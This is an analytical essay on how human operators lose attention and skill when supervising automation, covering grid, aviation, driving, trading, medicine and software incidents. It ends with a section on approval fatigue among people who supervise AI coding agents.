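The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, dates the first significant voltage swings to 10:30. In the half hour before the blackout, the grid also had episodes of oscillation. The French and Spanish operators damped these, but their measures reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. The Spanish operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was low during the oscillations. As the voltage rose again, they began to reconnect the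 reactors. Someone had to switch each one by hand, and at 12:32 the operators had about 58% of the total reactor capacity connected and ran out of time to connect the rest.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
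| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

These events took 24 seconds. The first loss was equivalent to only about 1.4% of Spain's electricity demand at the time. But the generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage up and caused more generators to disconnect. Automatic defences cut off customers, as they would in a power shortage, but this could not correct the excessive voltage, and reducing the load on the lines tends to raise the voltage further.

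Once losses cause further losses in this way, detecting the collapse when it is smaller gives an operator very little extra time. If the lost generation doubled every 5 seconds, for example, an operator who detected it at half the size would gain only 5 seconds.

Of the five accidents, this is the one in which more time alone seems most likely to have helped, if it had come before 12:32:57. The Spanish operators had already recognised that the voltage was rising and were responding suitably, and they still had 42% of the reactor capacity to connect. It is less clear how many minutes they would have needed, or whether the remaining reactors would have been enough. They also had no obvious reason to treat the situation as an emergency, because the grid had already recovered from several swings that morning.

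The system's design may have mattered more than the operators' speed here too. ENTSO-E found no single cause. Many renewable generators did not respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional ones did less to control it than the rules required. Spain also allowed voltages close to the level at which generators disconnect, and many generators had protection settings that did not match the requirements. The panel recommends better automatic voltage control by generators and defence plans that can cope with fast voltage changes, both of which would work within seconds, before an operator could do anything.

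## What watching a reliable machine does to attention

Before China Airlines flight 006 began to roll, the control wheel in front of the captain was tilted, but he did not act on it. Operators can miss a sign in plain view, and they seem to do so more often when their job is to watch a machine that nearly always works. Attention declines over a long watch, and people check reliable automation less often, so they notice trouble later. If they have not been controlling the process themselves, they may also take longer to understand it and decide what to do.

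### Long watches

In the 1940s, Britain's Royal Air Force asked for a study of lapses of attention during long watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simulated radar display, the Clock Test. A pointer moved one step round a blank dial each second and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. In the best-known version, 25 people watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. There were 12 double jumps in each half hour. The watchers missed about 16% in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. The National Academies describe the same pattern, an early drop in detection of about 10% followed by a slower decline.

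Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. A telephone call partway through the watch restored performance for a while, so tired eyes don't fully explain it.

Watchers can also miss more signals without seeing any less well, if they become more reluctant to report what they see. Suppose that a fault raises a reading by two standard deviations of its normal random variation. An operator who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report a fault only when

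P(reading if there is a fault) ÷ P(reading if there is none) > (1 − p) ÷ p

where p is the share of readings that come from a fault. The rarer faults are, the stronger the evidence has to be:

| Share of readings with a fault | Faults the operator reports |
|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 1% | 10% |

The operator is equally able to tell faults from normal readings in all three rows. If missing a fault is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the operator in the last row should go back to reporting 84% of faults. That would mean raising a false alarm on 16% of normal readings, which few people running a control room would tolerate for long.

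Mackworth's watchers had a signal every two and a half minutes on average. An operator on a quiet night shift may go weeks without one, so the Clock Test may understate the problem. But a real fault often stays on the display until someone sees it, while a double jump is over in a second.

### Complacency

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants because it has been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied it with 40 people in two flight-simulation experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In the main experiment, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one.

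For some participants, the routine caught malfunctions at a constant rate, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. People with the alternating routine caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for people with a constant routine. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

A more reliable routine can therefore leave more malfunctions undetected. The better constant routine missed 12.5% of malfunctions. If its users caught a third of those, about 8% of all malfunctions went undetected by both the machine and the person. The alternating routine missed 28% on average, but its users caught enough of these that only 5% went undetected by both. This is a poor reason to build inconsistent machines, because the extra checking takes effort that operators may need elsewhere.

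When watching for malfunctions was the participants' only task, they caught nearly all of the routine's failures, however reliable it was. So the problem in the main experiment was largely how people divided their attention. Some of this neglect may have been sensible, because a person with three tasks has to neglect something. But a routine that misses 7 malfunctions in 16 deserves close attention, and participants had evidently stopped watching it closely.

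These experiments count misses, but for a fault that stays on the display, a miss means a delay. If an operator checks a display every T seconds and each check has a probability p of catching the fault, then

average delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

On average, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks, plus a full interval for each check that misses it. Missed checks therefore add more delay when the operator checks less often. If the operator checks every 10 seconds and has a 90% chance of catching the fault each time, the average delay is about 6 seconds. With a check every 30 seconds and a 60% chance, it is 35 seconds.

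### Automation bias

People can also rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of alerts, instead of checking for themselves, which is called *automation bias*. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues gave volunteers a simulated flying task with instruments that were always correct. Some also had a computer that was supposed to alert them to events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that when the computer did not alert them to an event that the instruments showed, these volunteers responded wrongly about 41% of the time. Volunteers with no computer missed only 3% of the same events. People did even worse when the computer gave them false information.

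The 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit may be a real-life example. The crew tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. An automatic warning should have sounded but failed, and only one person on board survived. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) attributes the accident to reliance on the warning system. But pilots forgot items before such warnings existed, so the crew might have made the same mistake without one.

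Skitka's result shows that a person and a computer working together aren't two independent checks. Suppose the computer misses 1% of events and the person alone misses 3%. If the checks were independent, together they would miss 0.03%. But if the person misses 41% of events when the computer gives no warning, together they miss 0.41%. That is still better than either alone, but nearly 14 times worse than the designer may have expected. The result doesn't show that warning systems are harmful overall, because the experiment concentrated on the computer's failures, and a good warning system also catches many events that a busy pilot would have missed.

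### Out of the loop

Once operators notice a failure, they may also take longer to deal with it if they have not been controlling the process. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When it failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who had used full automation had seen the relevant information but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

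Later experiments also suggest that it helps to keep part of the job:

- In a flight simulation described in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task when the computer found the target and they released the weapon than when everything was automatic.
- Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. According to AviationPros' *Texas Tech Psychology Student Finds Less Automation Better for Air Traffic Controllers*, those with more automation were worse at detecting collisions after it failed.
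- Kaber and Endsley had 30 students remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. Students handled the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. But Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people who had left the carrying out to the computer recovered less well when it failed.

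In the box experiment, the kind of help that most improved normal performance also made recovery harder, which shows why designers find this problem hard to avoid. The students had to take over three times in each ten-minute trial, so, like the drivers in takeover experiments, they had far more practice than most operators get.

### More automation, worse recovery?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as higher in degree if the machine did more at one of the four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) or took over later stages. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. A tau of +1 means the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent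 relationship.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, operators performed better in routine conditions and had a lighter workload, but they performed worse after the automation broke down. Wickens calls this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

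The pattern was much stronger in six experiments in which the machine went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that operators should keep making at least some of the decisions, because they need an up-to-date picture of the situation to choose an action but not to receive the machine's choice.

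I would not put much weight on the −0.90. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown, and Dietrich Manzey, one of Onnasch's co-authors, worked on both. The general finding about breakdowns is also less solid than the one about routine work. Only five of the nine experiments behind it found that more automation made recovery worse. Because the method uses only rankings, it can't show how much slower recovery became. In most of the 18 experiments, the operators were students.

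Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. Crews used a computerised procedure system to run tests on the plant's pressure relief system, doing everything by hand in one condition and working with increasing degrees of automation in three others. As automation increased, the crews' situation awareness rose, their workload did not change, and they handled failures no worse.

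In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. Some of their objections are stronger than others.

They point out that a valve in the plant failed, while the procedure system kept working. A working system that helps people manage faults could well make them better at it. This is a fair point about the lumberjack effect as they define it. But operators often have to handle a process fault while the automation works as designed, as on flight 006, so the nuclear result is still relevant to whether automation slows an intervention.

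Their criticism of the situation awareness measure seems stronger. The questionnaire asked operators which plant readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews also answered after each scenario, and by then they might have worked out what had happened.

The sample was also small. With eight crews in each condition, a standard comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between each crew's scores in the two conditions. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the chance is about 23%. So the finding that failures caused no extra trouble is weak evidence that automation makes no difference. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues think those reports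 deserved more weight.

Jamieson and Skraaning argue instead that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Trained crews have procedures, colleagues who check their work and years of knowledge about the plant. These probably protect them, but accidents such as flight 006 show that experienced professionals can also lose track of what automation is doing.

The way the crews' task was set up may explain the result better than its complexity does. The crews worked through a procedure step by step with nothing else to attend to, and every scenario contained a stuck valve, so after the first they had reason to expect another. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants also detected failures very well when they had only one thing to watch. However, Onnasch's team found no sign that the number of tasks changed the trade-off, though they had few experiments to compare. Testing this explanation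 would require professional crews with several duties and a rare, unexpected failure of the automation itself.

### The Tempe crash

Research on driving is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found many more glances away from the road when a partly automated system was on, while studies comparing workload with that of manual driving had conflicting results. A crash in 2018 shows that looking away for a few seconds can be fatal.

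On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had been under computer control for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 miles an hour (72 km/h). One operator was on board to watch the road and take over if necessary. The times below are from the NTSB's 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
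|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Keeps changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and other | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds that it can't steer around her and holds back braking for a second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
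| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car detected Herzberg when she was about 110 metres ahead. At that speed, hard braking of 8 metres per second squared stops a car in about 25 metres, so a driver could have begun braking as late as 1.3 seconds before the impact and still stopped. That left about 4.3 seconds after the first detection to notice, understand, decide and move a foot to the brake. But the car did not alert the driver until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Because it was dark, a person would also have seen her later than the radar detected her. The Tempe police estimated that an attentive driver would have reacted about 44 metres away and stopped 13 metres short of her.

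The operator reached for the wheel about a second after looking up, which is faster than the average in takeover experiments. By then, even instant hard braking would have left the car travelling at about 33 km/h when it hit the woman. The decisive delay was the five seconds the operator spent looking down, which no amount of practice at quick takeovers could have made up.

The NTSB found that the operator had been looking at a personal phone throughout the trip, and named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also described the behavior as typical of automation complacency, although it could reasonably be called misconduct instead, and blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent it. The company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and it seldom checked the recordings from its in-car cameras. When someone steering by hand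 looks at a phone, the car soon drifts, but the automated car in Tempe had kept driving without incident each time the operator looked away before the crash.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

In Tempe the alert came too late, but a trader at Citigroup in London received warnings before anything had happened and dismissed them. On 2 May 2022, the trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the figure into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order worth $444 billion. According to 2024 notices from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority, a pop-up window then listed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss all the warnings without scrolling down.

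The trader had just entered the order and had not been through a long, dull watch, so the design of the warning probably mattered more. A warning is informative only if it appears much more often on bad orders than on good ones. If one order in 10,000 is seriously wrong, and a warning appears on every bad order but also on a fifth of the good ones, then only about one warning in 2,000 marks a bad order. A trader who dismisses warnings without reading them will almost always be right. If the warning appeared on just one good order in 1,000, about one warning in 11 would mark a bad order, and warnings would be worth reading. The same arithmetic explains *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many similar actions, such as those of an AI agent.

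Citigroup's automatic limits blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm meant to sell the shares gradually over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion worth of shares, and share prices in several European markets had briefly fallen.

The trader therefore intervened in time to stop more than 99% of what the algorithm had received. There was time to cancel largely because the algorithm sold slowly rather than all at once. The regulators fined the firm £61.6 million, partly because it had no absolute limit that would have rejected the whole order and partly because its staff were slow to pass on alerts about the trades. The order was more than 7,000 times larger than intended, so a fixed limit could have caught it without anyone having to notice it.

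### Checking the output of AI models

A person checking an AI model's answer often has time to read it, but a wrong answer may look as fluent as a right one. Something like automation bias also appeared in 2025 experiments on this kind of checking.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower overall than the others, although they had all taken a course on using AI. If the difference came entirely from those three cases, their scores on them were about 28 points lower on average.

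The other doctors had correct AI advice on the same cases, and no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing useful help rather than from automation bias. Skitka's experiment is easier to interpret because it included people who worked without the computer.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions in an image-labelling task. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Participants who had to correct the suggestions they rejected were more likely to accept wrong ones. The extra work gave them a reason to agree with the AI, so if a company measures its AI's quality by how often staff accept the output, the result may partly reflect the effort of disagreeing.

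Both experiments fit the older findings on automation bias, but they provide little evidence about vigilance or complacency, because the tasks were short and half of the cases in the doctors' trial contained an error. Someone who checks a model's work all day and finds one mistake in several hundred answers is much more like Parasuraman's participants with the constant routine.

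## How operators lose skill when the machine does the work

Operators can't relearn a lost skill during an emergency, whereas those who have only stopped watching can look up again in a moment. Automation can reduce skill in three ways: people who used to do the job by hand get out of practice, newcomers never learn to do it, and the organisation loses what experienced staff knew when they leave. A refresher course can revive a skill that people have stopped practising, but not one that nobody on the staff ever had.

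### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. All had learned to fly and navigate by hand early in their training. Only two still practised flying, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows the pilot where to steer) switched off. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

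The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. On the way into the airport, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds with the autopilot on and 15% with the autopilot and flight director off. For assigned altitudes, the figures were 2% and 10%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the sample was small.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. They could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but they lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum permitted height. Only one pilot made no such errors. Casner told Inside Science that flying this way requires a mental picture of the flight: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

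The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of such failures.

| Failure | Checked other instruments | What happened | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lags | 69% | 75% strayed from their altitude | 81% |
| One heading indicator is wrong | 63% | 38% strayed from their heading | 56% |
| All airspeed readings are wrong | 94% | 94% slowed until the stall warning went off | 94% |

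With one exception, every pilot noticed every failure and said so, but they had trouble dealing with the failures afterwards. In the airspeed failure, which resembles the one on Air France flight 447, all but one pilot eventually worked out what was wrong, though half of them set off the stall warning 4 to 13 times first.

Because of this kind of delay, losing skill at diagnosis adds more to the time a pilot needs than losing skill at hand-flying. Suppose that a practised pilot takes 5 seconds to notice a problem, 40 to understand it, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to act, a total of 60. If lack of practice doubles the time to act, the total rises to 65 seconds, but if it doubles the time to understand, the total rises to 100. Keeping track of the aircraft's position also shortens diagnosis, because the pilot has less to work out when the alarm sounds. Hand-flying still matters when there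 is little room for error, as on China Airlines flight 006.

The results are consistent with an older experiment. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their well-learned control skills, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Bainbridge was particularly worried about the loss of physical skill, but this experiment suggests that physical skill lasts longer than cognitive skill.

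But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing odd instrument readings. Those who said they practised this in their airline's training did no better than the others. This weakens the case that disuse was the cause, although the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. The test was also harder than a real flight, because the copilot was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

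The researchers suspect that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). The study had 16 pilots, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation might also arise because weaker pilots are more inclined to daydream.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

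In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. They compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after.

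Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than AI might have changed, though. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, but advanced growths are less common, and a study of this size could easily miss a decline. The doctors may also have been busier in the second period, because the 648 procedures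 leave out those they did with AI.

In a Norwegian trial, doctors found sizeable polyps in 56% of patients who had returned for surveillance and 30% of those who came with symptoms. At those rates, a change in the mix of patients could explain the whole drop in Poland only if the share of surveillance patients had fallen by about 22 percentage points. That would be a large shift, and the drop remained after Budzyń's team adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for factors they had recorded.

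The Norwegian trial is also the closest to a replication. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures show how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
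|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. But the trial does not rule out a loss of skill among experienced doctors, because the confidence interval for their results includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI also had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it.

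The two studies also measured doctors under different conditions. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients while the researchers measured their work on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it may have more to do with habits of attention than with skill. Even a temporary loss would matter to an operator, who has to take over during a normal working day with the automation, not after months without it.

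Pedersen's team also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. Doctors may improve with experience over that time, which could hide a loss. The colonoscopy evidence makes some loss of unaided performance plausible, but it comes mainly from one study that nobody has yet repeated with the same design.

### Skills that never form

Experienced pilots and doctors already had the skills they lost. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new skill when AI helps them from the start. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without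 AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the work, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the result applies to experienced people learning something new as well as to beginners.

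The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. A simple explanation is that people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, so they got more practice at what programmers have to do when software fails.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group into six patterns of use.

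| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
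| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and were no slower. But participants chose how to use the AI, so stronger programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The pattern with the best score included only two people.

The trial also used an older chat assistant, GPT-4o, and tested people immediately after the task. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of skill to be greater with AI agents, because a person using an agent doesn't have to think about how to phrase each question.

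Newer trials mostly agree with theirs. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, studied 55 computer science students who wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it, both immediately (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). The gap hardly changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT group had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

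Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that people learning a game made less progress when they could get AI help on demand, and that the gap remained weeks after training ended. Many of them knew the help was bad for their learning but still used it when the position got difficult.

AI help may also make people less willing to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People who had used AI did worse after losing access to it and were more likely to give up. Diagnosing a fault often means rejecting several wrong explanations in a row, so persistence is part of the skill. However, these were short exercises, and an engineer whose service is down has much stronger reasons to keep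 going.

Some research on students finds that AI improves learning, but *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found significant gains in programming courses only where students could still use AI in the test. Those gains show how well students perform with AI and are little evidence of how they would perform without it. None of these trials followed working professionals for years, so the long-term loss of skill is still an extrapolation.

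### Incidents in software that AI wrote

For a software engineer, the equivalent of a takeover is being called to fix a broken service. Increasingly, AI wrote the code. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, and engineers approve it.

In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk to software developers, Reed describes an incident that lasted several days. A company had two versions of a service, one in the programming language Java and one in Go. The Go version mishandled an unusual case, and the person who wrote it had left long before. The engineers did not know Go, so they asked an AI to translate the relevant piece of Java, and then had trouble reviewing the result. Nobody had asked for tests, and the AI's code caused a second incident. Reed, who manages incident response at the financial company Chime, estimates that relying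 on AI made the incident two to three times as long.

He adds that he can't prove this, since nobody knows how long the engineers would have taken without AI. They knew so little Go that they might have been even slower. Reed thinks that if the team had mentioned it was using AI, the person coordinating the response would have looked for someone who knew Go.

Larger datasets measure how often software fails, but not how long people take to repair it. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Incidents per merged code change rose by 243%, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31%. The 243% figure is hard to reconcile with the report's finding that monthly incidents rose by 58% and merged changes per developer by 16%. If the number of developers stayed the same, those figures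 would imply a rise of only about 36% in incidents per change. The figures may come from different sets of companies. Faros also sells software for tracking this kind of problem.

Other evidence on the quality of AI-written code points in both directions:

- Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises a large research programme on software delivery, which found that AI increases output but often makes software less stable.
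- *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that code written with AI took longer to settle down and needed more later changes.
- *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that engineers had to withdraw AI-generated code less often than human-written code.
- *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found no sign that developers spent disproportionately more time fixing bugs after submitting AI-written changes.

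Even if AI-written code failed less often, each failure could take longer to fix because fewer people understood the code. The evidence that fixes do take longer is mostly accounts like Reed's. No one has shown that working engineers are losing ability, either. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of the practitioners surveyed named skill degradation as a problem, but the same share reported significant learning benefits from AI, and the survey did not test their skills.

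### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

The Go service had also become harder to repair because its author had left. An organisation can lose knowledge this way even if no individual forgets anything, and it may not notice for years.

Suppose a tenth of a plant's operators leave each year, and their replacements have only ever monitored the automation. After 7 years, 48% of the staff have run the plant by hand, but a randomly chosen crew of four still has a 93% chance of including one of them. In these early years, nearly every crew has a colleague who remembers how to run the plant by hand, so crews cope with emergencies and managers see no problem. After 20 years, only 12% of the staff have that experience, and the chance that a crew includes one of them has fallen to 40%.

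Writing things down helps, but people tend to leave it until last. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a company where on-call engineers are expected to update their instructions after each incident. Nobody enforces this, and fixing whatever is broken takes priority.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that some radiotherapy staff who use AI to plan treatments already fear this kind of loss. They said their skills in planning and checking by hand had faded, and one doubted that they could manage if the system went down for a week. A physicist also described losing confidence: "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." These are impressions rather than measurements, but a team that distrusts its own judgement will probably be slower to overrule a machine.

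### Which skills an operator can give up

People have always let some skills go when machines took over, usually with good reason. Reed gives the example of assembly language, the low-level instructions that programmers once wrote by hand and that programs called compilers now produce. Hardly anyone misses writing it, because compilers very rarely make mistakes, a programmer can usually work around one, and there is normally time to find a specialist. An AI that writes code from a request in English is not yet as reliable as a compiler.

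Whether a skill is worth keeping depends on how often an operator will need it and what happens without it:

yearly value of practice = takeovers per year × reduction in the chance of failure × cost of a failure

Suppose each operator faces a takeover once in 1,000 years of work, practice cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 20%, and a failure costs $100 million. Practice is then worth $30,000 per operator per year. If the automation becomes ten times as reliable, practice is worth only $3,000, and the company might reasonably stop paying for it. But operators who take over less often learn less from their work, so the gap between those who practise and those who don't may widen. *Managing the Human Fallback* argues that as AI improves, firms can rely on it at less cost, but the human skill it displaces becomes harder to maintain.

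The time available also matters, because an operator with hours to spare can look up a forgotten detail, while one who has to act within a minute must already know what to do. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz partly because a programmer can correct a syntax error with a quick search. Similarly, an airline could let its pilots forget how to tune an old radio beacon if they had a card with the steps on it, but they would still need to know where the aircraft was, which they couldn't look up on a card.

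For a rare takeover, an operator still needs to be able to:

- keep track of what the system is doing and what it should do next
- recognise a wrong reading by checking it against an independent one
- narrow down a fault far enough to choose a safe response
- switch off the automation or bring the system to a safe state, and know which tasks the automation will stop doing
- control the system by hand, if it has no safe state or can't reach one by itself.

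An airline pilot needs all five, and may need them within a minute. If a company can restore yesterday's version of its software, its engineer mainly needs to recognise that today's version is at fault and know how to switch back. The engineer can then take the rest of the day to find the cause.

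## Supervising AI agents that act faster than people can read

An AI coding agent can search files, write code, run commands and react to the results faster than its user can read what it did. As the agent's operator, the user can supervise it in three ways.

| How the operator supervises | What the agent does meanwhile | What the operator needs time for |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Waits | Reading and judging every request. There is no deadline, but the work stops until the operator answers |
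| Watching and interrupting | Keeps working | Noticing a bad step and stopping the agent before it takes effect, possibly within seconds |
| Reviewing finished work | Has stopped | Finding mistakes before anyone relies on the result. For an action that nobody can undo, this is too late |

Many people mix these. A programmer might approve the agent's plan, let it run, and read the changed code at the end.

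### Approving each step

Requiring approval for each step keeps the operator in the loop and sets no time limit, but the operator also wants to get work done. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day. Judging each request properly takes 20 seconds, or about 33 minutes a day, while clicking "approve" after 2 seconds takes about 3 minutes a day. On most days the quick click has no bad consequences because nearly all the requests are harmless, and this is how approval fatigue sets in.

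Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that people read plans but approve commands without paying much attention, though people may also have stronger opinions about plans.

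In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and at one point in each session a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

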